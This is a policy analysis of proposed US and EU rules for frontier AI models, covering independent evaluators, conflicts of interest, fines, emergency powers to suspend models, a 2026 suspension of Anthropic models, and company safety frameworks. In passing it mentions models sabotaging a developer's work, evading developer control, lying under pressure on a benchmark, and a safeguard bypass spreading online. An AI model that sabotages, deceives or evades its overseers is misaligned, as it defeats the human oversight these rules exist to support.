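The EU Code of Practice focuses on outside testing of the model itself. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests, and to give those evaluators adequate access, information and time. A developer can skip outside testing if the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if the developer searches early enough and still finds no qualified evaluator. In the second case, the developer must take the added uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

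That exception is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but it gives a developer little reason to search hard or pay well. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. A company that offered a low fee and an impossible schedule could probably meet that condition without receiving any suitable applications.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Under all of these arrangements, the developer would normally choose and pay its reviewer. According to Keith, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia said in December that lawmakers in his state were considering whether to make audits mandatory and how to prevent the resulting conflicts of interest.

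The FRONTIER Act bars a developer from hiring a compliance auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and from making the auditor's fee depend on the result. The auditor still has a financial reason to keep its client. An assessor with two clients that each pay $20 million a year would lose half its income if a harsh report drove one of them away. The bill does not prevent a developer from switching to a more lenient IVO after a bad report.

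Auditors could have a larger conflict of interest if they also sell other services to the developers they audit. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and about $27 million from other work for the company, which collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal. Congress then barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the listed companies they audit. The FRONTIER Act does not expressly ban this for compliance auditors, and a testing company could easily earn more from helping a developer build its safeguards than from auditing them. The Under Secretary would set the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs and could include such a ban.

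Credit rating agencies had a similar problem, because the banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. The official US inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Conflicts of interest were only part of the cause, because the agencies also relied on models that badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. An honest IVO could make a comparable mistake about AI.

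An experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat gives better evidence on how to reduce these conflicts. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. In results published in 2013, Esther Duflo and other economists found that these auditors reported 7% of plants as exceeding the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had some of their readings repeated. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

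Anthropic's proposal includes two of these changes as possible safeguards. Agencies could assign evaluators at random, particularly in high-stakes cases, and a common industry fund could pay the evaluators. The proposal also mentions disclosure of shareholdings and a waiting period before an evaluator's staff can take jobs in the industry. A waiting period seems particularly useful because developers can pay these specialists much more than a nonprofit can.

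The FRONTIER Act has a version of the third change. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an earlier one. The second assessor could not remeasure the probability of a disaster the way inspectors in Gujarat could remeasure a chimney, but could repeat a jailbreak test or recalculate a score from the original records. An IVO that expected these checks would have a good reason to do the work properly.

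Letting developers choose their assessors could have advantages. King argues that a market would draw in former AI engineers, insurance veterans and experts from government safety institutes, and that companies would avoid assessors with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. Random assignment would weaken this competition, and it could send a developer an assessor that doesn't understand its systems. King traces the idea of such a market to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic.

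But companies would probably also avoid assessors with a reputation for being strict, and competition would reward rigor only if someone penalized lenient assessors. A workable compromise would let the Under Secretary assign an IVO at random from those qualified for the particular risk. If Congress let developers choose their own IVOs, it could at least require them to explain publicly why they changed IVOs, as American listed companies must disclose when they change auditors.

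### Losing a license, and immunity from lawsuits

The FRONTIER Act would hold IVOs accountable mainly through the threat of losing their licenses. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a license if the IVO's plan was materially misleading, if the IVO departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, if it lost its independence, or if its methods became obsolete. An IVO would also lose its license if a model it had verified failed to meet the required level of safety, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer ignored.

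That exception protects an assessor that did its job. It also gives an IVO a reason to list every weakness it can imagine, so it can point to the right one after an accident. A report with 300 recommendations would protect the IVO well but help the developer very little. The Under Secretary could discourage this by requiring IVOs to rank their findings and separate the corrections they consider essential from the rest.

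Revocation is also harder when there are few assessors. If three IVOs served all the very large developers, closing one would force its clients to turn to the other two, which might already be fully booked. An official who knew this might tolerate poor work for too long.

Lawsuits would put almost no additional pressure on a licensed IVO, because the bill makes it immune from claims for losses when a catastrophic risk from a model it assessed materializes. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's willful misconduct, which the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from a federal law that shields makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products.

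This protection covers carelessness, even gross negligence, and is broader still for property damage. If a criminal used a model to shut down a port and caused $2 billion in damage without injuring anyone, the port could not recover anything from the IVO, even if the IVO had deliberately hidden the danger. The government could still revoke the IVO's license, and the immunity does not extend to the developer.

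The sponsors have a practical reason for offering immunity. An IVO might earn $40 million a year, while a disaster that killed 10,000 people could lead to claims of $130 billion at the value per death used earlier. Few insurers would cover that risk, and qualified people might refuse to do the work. Capping damages would address this almost as well as full immunity. Congress could make an IVO liable for negligence up to, say, five times its yearly fee from the developer and require it to carry insurance for that amount. Insurers would then have a reason to check how carefully each IVO worked.

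### Whether there are enough evaluators

Anthropic recommends public funding and published standards to increase the supply of independent evaluators. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, report every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand, and how independent they are.

The number of people needed might be fairly small. If there were five very large developers and each six-monthly assessment took 20 specialists four months, the ten assessments a year would take 800 person-months, or about 67 people working full time. But these people would need to understand frontier models, biology or hacking well enough to challenge the developers' own experts, and the developers are trying to hire the same people. Under the bill, an IVO could subcontract parts of an assessment to specialist laboratories, which would make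 it easier to find the expertise.

*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the newsletter amuse on X, warns that a shortage of assessors could work like a ban, as if only three firms in the country could inspect bridges and each appointment took nine months. The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this because a developer does not need an IVO's approval before it releases a model. A newcomer could still have trouble, because once the IVO system is running, a company that becomes very large has 90 days to hire an IVO, with no exception if all of them are busy.

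According to Keith, Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA said at the December panel that lawmakers should first define what an audit would measure and against which standards, perhaps drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. A compliance audit can take most of its standard from the developer's safety framework, but an adequacy assessment has no such document. His objection is therefore much stronger for adequacy assessments, and hiring more assessors would not answer it.

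### What evaluators have been able to see

So far, outsiders have had only the access that companies chose to give them. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 before publication, as METR disclosed at the time. A year later, METR and Redwood Research also accepted limits on their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator working under such limits can still find a great deal, but readers cannot tell how much the limits affected its conclusions.

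Something closer to Anthropic's proposal has been tried on a small scale. In October 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that one of its models would sabotage the company's work, and broadly agreed that the risk was very low. The review covered only one kind of risk, and because Anthropic had volunteered for it, it provides little evidence about how a reluctant developer would behave.

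The FRONTIER Act would give reviewers a legal right of access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. A developer's security rules for an IVO must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored", and the IVO must describe any material limit on its access in its report. Developers have more freedom to restrict compliance auditors, and may forbid them to take notes or copy documents and require them to work on the developer's premises. Without notes or copies, an auditor would find it hard to compare hundreds of pages of test records with a promise in the safety framework.

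In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, which is more than any of these texts require. An evaluator who is present every week could see a new internal model before engineers start relying on it, or notice that a hacking test has an open connection to the internet, whereas one who visits twice a year would probably learn about either only afterward.

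These promises are voluntary, and the companies could narrow or end them. Evaluators who work beside a developer's staff every day may also come to share the staff's view of what is normal. Bank regulators keep examiners inside the largest American banks and try to limit this effect by moving them to different banks after a few years. A law could adopt that practice and give embedded evaluators the right to report directly to the government. The FRONTIER Act already calls for "ongoing" assessment, which might allow an IVO to keep staff on site but does not require it to.

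### Private assessors or government ones

OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's audit provision but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. It was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outsiders to assess developers' work. As CBS describes the provision, OpenAI accepted the more demanding check, in which an outsider judges whether a company's precautions are sufficient, though OpenAI would choose its own outsider.

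Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, thinks the government should evaluate AI models itself. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, he believes private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. His American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026 with New York Republican Mike Lawler, would give the National Security Agency 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to examine a covered model before its release.

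Security clearances are an advantage in judging whether a model helps with weapons, because an assessor who doesn't know what foreign hackers or weapons programs can already do may misjudge how much the model adds. But the government routinely gives clearances to employees of private contractors, and could give them to IVO staff. Capacity is a problem for the government too. The Gottheimer-Lawler bill would let a developer release its model if the government missed the deadline, so an agency with too few staff could approve models by default.

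Government assessors would not depend on developers for their income, but they would have other conflicts of interest. The government buys AI models, including for military use, and wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones. An administration could also be harder on a company it disliked. Anthropic's proposal allows for a government agency that might eventually supplement or replace private evaluators. The proposal's suggested protections include applying the same standards to all models of equivalent capability.

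King would have IVOs assess the companies, while CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, would develop shared methods for measuring what models can do, so that two assessors testing the same model would get comparable results. He wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI. The June discussion draft would have authorized $100 million a year for it, ten times its current funding.

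## Penalties and the power to stop a model

An outside assessor can find a serious weakness in a model's safeguards, but someone still has to make the developer fix it. Most of these texts rely on fines. Some would also let the government stop a model, because a fine cannot undo a catastrophe and may be too small to deter a very rich company.

### What a violation would cost

Under the bill text on Rep. Trahan's website, a developer that breaks the FRONTIER Act's rules on transparency, audits or incident reports would owe up to $1 million per violation. Each day a violation continues would count as a separate violation. Very large developers would face the same maximum for breaking most of the rules on IVO assessments.

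Anthropic proposes fines that rise with a developer's global annual revenue and with repeated violations, but it leaves the percentage to legislators. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, according to the news site TensorFeed. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

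Suppose a company with $50 billion in annual revenue breaks one rule for 30 days.

| Text | Maximum fine | Time the company needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | $30 million | About 5 hours |
| SB 53 (California) | $1 million | About 11 minutes |
| RAISE Act (New York), first violation | $1 million | About 11 minutes |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | About 11 days |
| Anthropic's proposal | Depends on the rate; 1% would be $500 million | About 4 days at 1% |

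A single violation would have to last 1,500 days, or more than four years, before the FRONTIER Act's fine reached the EU maximum. The flat amount is much harsher on small companies. Developer B, the hypothetical laboratory with heavy spending and few customers, averages $20 million a year in revenue, so a $30 million fine would equal 18 months of its revenue.

For the larger company, breaking the rule could be profitable. Suppose it could earn an extra $200 million by skipping a month of promised tests and launching early, and thinks it has a 50% chance of getting caught. Its expected fine would be at most $15 million under the FRONTIER Act, compared with $750 million under the EU rule. This comparison leaves out bad publicity and the court orders the US Attorney General could seek, but the model might be on sale for weeks before either had much effect.

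The total could be higher if one failure counts as several violations. The bill does not explain how to count violations, so a developer that broke ten promises in its safety framework for 30 days might owe $30 million or $300 million. The penalty for a short delay is small; in the Medicare case, if the FRONTIER Act had applied and OpenAI's report had been due on 3 September, filing it a week late would have cost at most $7 million.

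The bill's list of finable violations also leaves out refusing to show officials the unredacted assessment, and it does not clearly include ignoring an IVO's corrections, even where the regulations make those corrections mandatory. The Attorney General could ask a court to order compliance in both cases, but adding both violations to the list would be simpler.

Anthropic's list covers failing to run evaluations, publish a safety framework or report incidents, but not failing to follow the framework. A developer that broke its framework's commitments and admitted it in its yearly certificate might owe no penalty.

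### Anthropic's options for blocking a model

Anthropic's June proposal offers several enforcement options that legislators could combine. Under one of them, an agency would review developers' documents and outside evaluations for four violations:

- The developer did not complete or publish a required document or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the work properly.
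- The developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards.

The agency could then seek a fine or a ban on deploying further covered models until the developer corrected the violation. In extreme cases it could seek limits on a model already in use.

A ban on releasing further models could work better than a fine against a large company. A developer that cannot launch its next model until it publishes a required risk report will probably finish the report quickly. But the ban is a poor remedy for the fourth violation, because the dangerous model is already on sale and blocking the next one would not make the current one safer. The agency would therefore have to argue that the case was extreme.

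Anthropic also suggests limits on the agency, which might have to sue for every remedy and might have no power to act on its own assessment of risk. For imminent risks, the courts could hear the case quickly, or the agency could act first, but its measure would expire after a set period unless a court upheld it.

The European Commission can already require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine one that refuses.

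### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let developers release a model only if they take part in federal tests. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition, but it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

An order could apply to everyone, or only to certain users, certain uses, or versions that lack a particular safeguard. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by fine-tuning the model and renaming it.

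| Stage | What the Secretary needs | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional order | A preliminary determination, and notice to the developer unless the danger is too urgent | Up to 45 days |
| Final order | A written finding with facts and reasons, after any hearing the developer requests | 90 days |
| Renewal | A new finding based on current facts | Up to 90 days each time |

The developer would have ten days to request a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary would also have to share the evidence and show that it is adequate, but would be ruling on their own order to stop the model.

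Courts would have only a late and limited role. The federal district court in Washington could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. No court could review a provisional order before a final order was issued, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse after 45 days, the developer might never get an ordinary ruling on it. The Secretary could not repeat the order on the same facts, but 45 days is a long time for a commercial product to be unavailable.

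"Imminent" may also restrict the Secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Read literally, this definition covers a risk that exists now even if the disaster could be years away. A model that would help novices make a biological weapon presents that risk on its first day on sale, even if no attacker could finish the work for a year. This reading would let the Secretary act while the disaster could still be prevented, but it would also turn an emergency power into a fairly general one. A court might reject this reading because it leaves the word "imminent" with almost no effect.

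If the department has published methods for judging such risks, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before making a formal finding. If it never publishes any, the Secretary can make the finding without one. Congress could set a deadline for publishing the methods.

Anyone who defied an order would owe up to $10 million per violation per day, and a willful violation could lead to ten years in prison. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so prison would probably deter its executives more than the fine. No penalty would help much if the developer had already published the model's weights, because the order would bind the developer and people who knowingly act with it, but not strangers who had downloaded a copy.

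### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft bill (CNA carries the Reuters account in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). Under the draft, the government could stop a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm large enough to meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's evasion of its developer's control.

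Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal district judge in Washington to suspend the model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the bill as an early, private draft, so these terms may change.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the draft represents the June proposals. Its power to stop a model seems to follow the more cautious of the June options. In June, a "significant" risk could be enough for a violation, but the draft requires an imminent one. The reported grounds for stopping a model do not include automated research, which was one of the four risks listed in June, or chemical and nuclear weapons, which the FRONTIER Act covers. If the reports are complete, a judge could not suspend a model on the ground that it was about to help someone carry out a nerve-gas attack.

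An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment. If it discovered the danger in the first week of a two-month assessment, it might not have to report it until the end. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour period for IVO referrals starts when the assessor reaches its conclusion.

### One biological risk under each plan

Suppose a trick for getting past a public model's safeguards spreads online. On 1 March an outside evaluator concludes that the trick lets novices get effective help with a dangerous pathogen. The developer expects to need six weeks to fix the problem and wants to keep selling the model in the meantime.

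Under Anthropic's June proposal, the evaluator's finding would count as a violation, and the agency could sue. If legislators had adopted the option for provisional remedies, the agency could restrict the model at once and defend its decision in court afterward. If a government laboratory had discovered the trick and the evaluator had missed it, an agency with no power to act on its own assessment would first have to persuade the evaluator or the developer to repeat the test.

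Under the FRONTIER Act, the IVO would refer the case to the Secretary by 4 March. The Secretary could issue a provisional order that day without warning the developer, using evidence from any source, including intelligence agencies. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and could last until 18 April. If the developer finished an adequate repair on 12 April, the Secretary would have to lift the order early.

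Under Anthropic's October draft, the evaluator would also report by 4 March, and Commerce would then ask the judge to order the suspension. Ordinary federal court rules let a judge issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without first hearing the other side. Such an order can last up to 14 days. If the draft keeps those rules, the need for a judge might delay the suspension by only a day or two in a case this clear.

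The delay could be much longer if experts disagreed about whether the trick helped novices. A judge with no technical staff might want several days of testimony, and the model would probably stay on sale during that time. Under the FRONTIER Act, the model could be off the market while the two sides argued.

| | Anthropic's June proposal, with court enforcement | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October draft, as reported |
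|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A court, at the agency's request | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request |
| Evidence | A finding by the developer or evaluator | Any evidence that supports a preliminary determination | Enough to convince a judge that the risk is imminent |
| Speed | No set deadline; provisional or fast-track action possible | The same day | Possibly hours, but longer if experts disagree |
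| The model during a dispute | On sale, unless a provisional remedy applies | Suspended | On sale until the judge acts |

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government has already stopped a frontier model without any of these laws. On Friday 12 June 2026, two days after publishing its proposal, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter ordered the company to cut off access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied.

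Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic the first known use of US export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national-security grounds. The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, cited a section that allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies. It required Anthropic to get an individual license before sharing Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 with any foreign national.

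Commerce has fairly regularly sent companies private letters telling them that they need a license to export semiconductors to China, according to the legal journal Just Security. Using such a letter to control who may use a chatbot was new, and its legality is open to doubt because a user receives the model's answers but not the model itself. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that the letter targeted the models rather than particular outputs, and that Commerce has said potential access does not count as a release of technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

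The letter did not explain the danger in detail. In *BIS's legal theory for ordering Anthropic to shut down Fable access*, Bullock (2026), who had read the letter, described it as mostly legalese. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration and said it revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that Amazon and other companies had warned the department about the models.

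The government may have known more than it told Anthropic. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* argues that if officials thought a bypass could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access before settling the technical questions. That makes sense when the harm would be hard to reverse, but much less so if, as Anthropic claims, the same help was already available from its competitors.

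By 27 June the government had let a group of US organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again (about 100, according to reports Engadget cites). Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and access began to return the next day. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* reports that Anthropic would give the government access to models before release, share information about misuse, and add filters for harmful cyber requests. The filters would temporarily send some ordinary coding tasks to an older model.

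Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026). President Trump's June order on testing did not authorize mandatory preclearance, but Commerce approved the model under a different law, without publishing criteria.

Under the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, Lutnick would have had to determine that Fable 5 presented an imminent catastrophic risk, describe the danger and state the conditions for lifting the order. He would also have had to notify Congress within three days. In the actual case, several lawmakers said the following week that they had received no formal briefing, according to Simple News Channel's *White House’s Anthropic move jolts Congress back into the AI debate* (2026). If Anthropic is right that the evidence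 showed a few minor flaws, those flaws would have fallen far short of the bill's threshold. But the suspension lasted 19 days, well within the 45 days allowed for a provisional order, so ordinary court review would probably have come too late to help.

The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This rule might have barred the export-control letter. But the government could have argued that the rule didn't apply because the letter was meant to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, not to prevent an imminent catastrophe. Since the letter gave almost no reasons, that claim would have been hard to disprove.

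Anthropic's June proposal would have given an agency little basis for acting against Fable 5. Outside testers had examined the safeguards before release, and according to Anthropic, none had found a bypass that worked broadly. But the proposal does not stop the government from using other laws, so Commerce could still have used export law.

The October draft goes further and would forbid any other department, agency or official to suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that Commerce could not shut down a model on its own, even after finding an imminent risk. Commerce might still be able to use its export powers for another stated reason, depending on the exact wording.

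Anthropic's complaint about the process behind the June suspension is fair, though the company has an obvious interest in making another suspension harder. It said at the time that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts", and a letter without details does not meet that standard.

### Political misuse and failure to act

A government could also use the power to stop models to punish a company. The administration had been in conflict with Anthropic for months before the June order. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that a federal judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the label. This conflict shows why a developer might not want one political appointee to hold the power to stop models. It does not show that the June order was retaliation, and Commerce lifted the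 order within three weeks.

A provisional order could cost a company more than the fines. If the company with $50 billion in revenue earned half of it from one model, a 45-day suspension could cost about $3.1 billion, twice the maximum EU fine in the earlier example. Congress could reduce the risk of misuse by letting a court review a provisional order after a week. If the order stayed in force until the court ruled, the government could still act quickly, which is what makes the power useful.

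The opposite danger is that officials never use the power. The FRONTIER Act allows but does not require the Secretary to issue an emergency order, and the Secretary could do nothing after a referral from an IVO without explaining why. That is a realistic possibility under a president who, CNA reports, has dismissed calls to slow the technology as "negative forces". Under Anthropic's October draft, only Commerce could go to the judge, so a reluctant department could prevent any suspension. Either bill could be amended to require the department to send Congress written reasons within a week whenever it declined to act on an evaluator's warning.

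### Whether the agency could do the work

The FRONTIER Act gives most of its duties to the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but it does little to establish the office beyond defining the position in one sentence. The bill authorizes no money for the office and gives it no special power to hire technical experts, and fees from developers may pay only for registration.

Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to issue three sets of regulations after public comment and set up confidential channels for incident and risk reports. The government would first have to appoint an Under Secretary and hire staff. The June discussion draft gave much of this work to CAISI, which already exists, and would have greatly increased its funding.

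The Commerce Secretary alone would choose the Under Secretary, whereas the president nominates the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary before issuing an emergency order but would not have to follow the advice.

These problems are fixable, since Congress often funds agencies through separate spending bills and the sponsors could add hiring powers and Senate confirmation to a revised text. If they did not, the office might miss real dangers or depend too heavily on warnings from a developer's rivals. It would also find a provisional order much easier to issue than a final one, because the former requires so little proof. Under Anthropic's October draft, a department with few experts would probably have trouble convincing a judge at all.

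### Models that are still inside the company

Stopping deployment may not be enough if the danger begins before release. OpenAI had not released one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack, so a ban on selling it would not have prevented the break-in.

The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem. Its emergency powers also cover development and internal use, so the Secretary could halt a training run or a dangerous test. Anthropic's June proposal would let an agency restrict "already-deployed models" but doesn't define the term. The proposal refers elsewhere to internal deployment, so the agency could probably restrict a model that only employees use, but it is unclear whether it could restrict one still in training.

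Anthropic's October draft may have a more serious gap. According to reports, it includes a power to block a model's "release or use", while its ban on suspensions by other agencies also covers development. If the text matches those reports, a judge might be unable to stop a dangerous training run, and no other federal official would be allowed to.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the October draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA. As reported, the draft's power to stop a model is weaker, because it covers fewer dangers, needs a judge's agreement and may not reach models in development. People who worry more about political misuse of that power than about government inaction could still prefer the draft, because an independent judge would examine the evidence before a company lost its product. The draft also includes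 whistleblower protections, which the FRONTIER Act lacks.

### What the states could still do

If federal officials are slow or unwilling to act, state law is the main alternative. The FRONTIER Act's original preemption clause would limit state laws on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. But the clause bars only "new substantive obligations" and does not define "new". California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not new because the law has been in force since January 2026.

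The preemption clause would also protect companies that have no duties under the rest of the bill, because it covers anyone who builds an AI model, with no compute threshold. Developer A, whose model used 4×10^25 FLOP, would have no federal duties, yet no state could newly require it to publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks. The same would be true of a company that distilled a dangerous model into a small one. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause has no end date. Under the June discussion draft, the broadest limits on states would have expired after three years, along with the federal transparency and audit duties, unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

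States could keep enforcing general laws that do not target AI developers, so California's public-nuisance lawsuit against OpenAI could probably continue. They could also regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. The three preempted areas do not clearly include a power to stop a dangerous model, and the rule that makes emergency orders exclusive applies only to federal officials. A state could try to create its own emergency power, though developers would argue that it conflicts with the federal power.

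State attorneys general could help enforce the FRONTIER Act. Those who opted in would receive incident reports and IVO assessments, and could sue for the $1 million daily fines or for an order to comply, but they would have no part in emergency orders. They would normally have to notify the US Attorney General before suing. A federal lawsuit over the same violation would put theirs on hold, and the hold would remain if the federal case ended with a binding decision on the merits. A federal government friendly to a developer could therefore sue first and seek only a small penalty. Even so, a second set of enforcers, many from the opposing political party, would make it harder to ignore a violation completely.

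Anthropic's October draft would override state and local rules in nearly the same three areas, according to Business Today. In June, the company had opposed preemption unless the federal law matched or exceeded "the strongest measures proposed" in its own plan, and had said that complying with the federal law should not protect a developer from liability under other state laws.

The FRONTIER Act does not meet that condition. Its emergency power is stronger than anything Anthropic asked for, but its compute threshold is ten times higher, its fines do not rise with revenue, and it would not require developers to publish regular reports on the risks from all their models.

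Anthropic's own draft may not meet it either, because a power to stop only imminent risks is weaker than the June option of acting on significant ones. Anthropic could answer that this was only an option, and that the company had also suggested starting with lighter enforcement and going through the courts. But if Congress starts with a light federal law, states have more reason to keep their power to pass stricter ones. The preemption clause in Trahan's November outline would let them keep that power.

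## How the proposed duties compare with voluntary safety frameworks

Without a federal law, the decision to hold back a dangerous model depends mostly on safety frameworks that the companies wrote themselves. In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models for serious risks before release. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below that level.

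Legislators then borrowed heavily from the companies' safety frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes these frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Many of the proposed duties would therefore turn existing promises into legal obligations. The companies' record of keeping those promises since 2023 gives some idea of how much that would change.

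### What five safety frameworks contain

The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 has four danger thresholds. A model crosses the first if it significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, and the second if it can replace the scarce experts needed to design new ones. It crosses the third if people rely on it so heavily that it could commit disastrous sabotage. The fourth covers automated research, and Anthropic would consider it crossed if its models could replace all of its researchers and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI had probably doubled the pace of AI progress.

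For each threshold, the policy lists Anthropic's plan beside its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following unilaterally. For the threshold on new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry use safeguards that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to defeat. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of request, and to advise policymakers on the threat.

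Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold for hacking, although the company's June proposal would make every covered developer test for it. Anthropic deals with hacking in a separate document that it wrote to comply with California law. The policy covers chemical weapons, which the proposal omits.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two capability levels. OpenAI does not release a model with "High" capability until its safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. A model with "Critical" capability also needs such safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, on the blog ailabwatch, found the new version clearly better but objected that it generally does not specify how sure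 OpenAI must be that a safeguard works.

| Company and version | Dangers with thresholds | What happens at a threshold | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by models, automated research | Planned safeguards; a duty to delay only in some competitive situations | Required for some risk reports; yearly check of procedures |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons, hacking, AI that improves itself | High: no release without safeguards. Critical: safeguards during development too | Optional |
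| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, manipulation, automated research, and provisionally loss of control | An internal body must accept a written safety argument before general release | Optional |
| Meta, February 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons, hacking | High: no release. Critical: Meta stops development | Optional |
| xAI, August 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons, hacking, loss of control | Safeguards must keep test scores within set limits | Optional |

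xAI's limits are unusually easy to check. Its model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions, and must lie in fewer than half of its answers on a benchmark that pressures models to lie. But a model that lied 49% of the time would pass, so a precise threshold can still be a weak one.

Each of the five companies controls the text of its own framework, and none gives an outsider a veto over changes. Anthropic has the most formal procedure. Its chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and its board approves them. The board must first consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic created to protect its public mission.

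### The duties side by side

| Duty | What companies already do by choice | What a proposed law would make compulsory | What none of the five frameworks promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Test major models for some catastrophic risks | Tests for all four enumerated risks (Anthropic's proposal) | To hold a release until an outside tester approves it |
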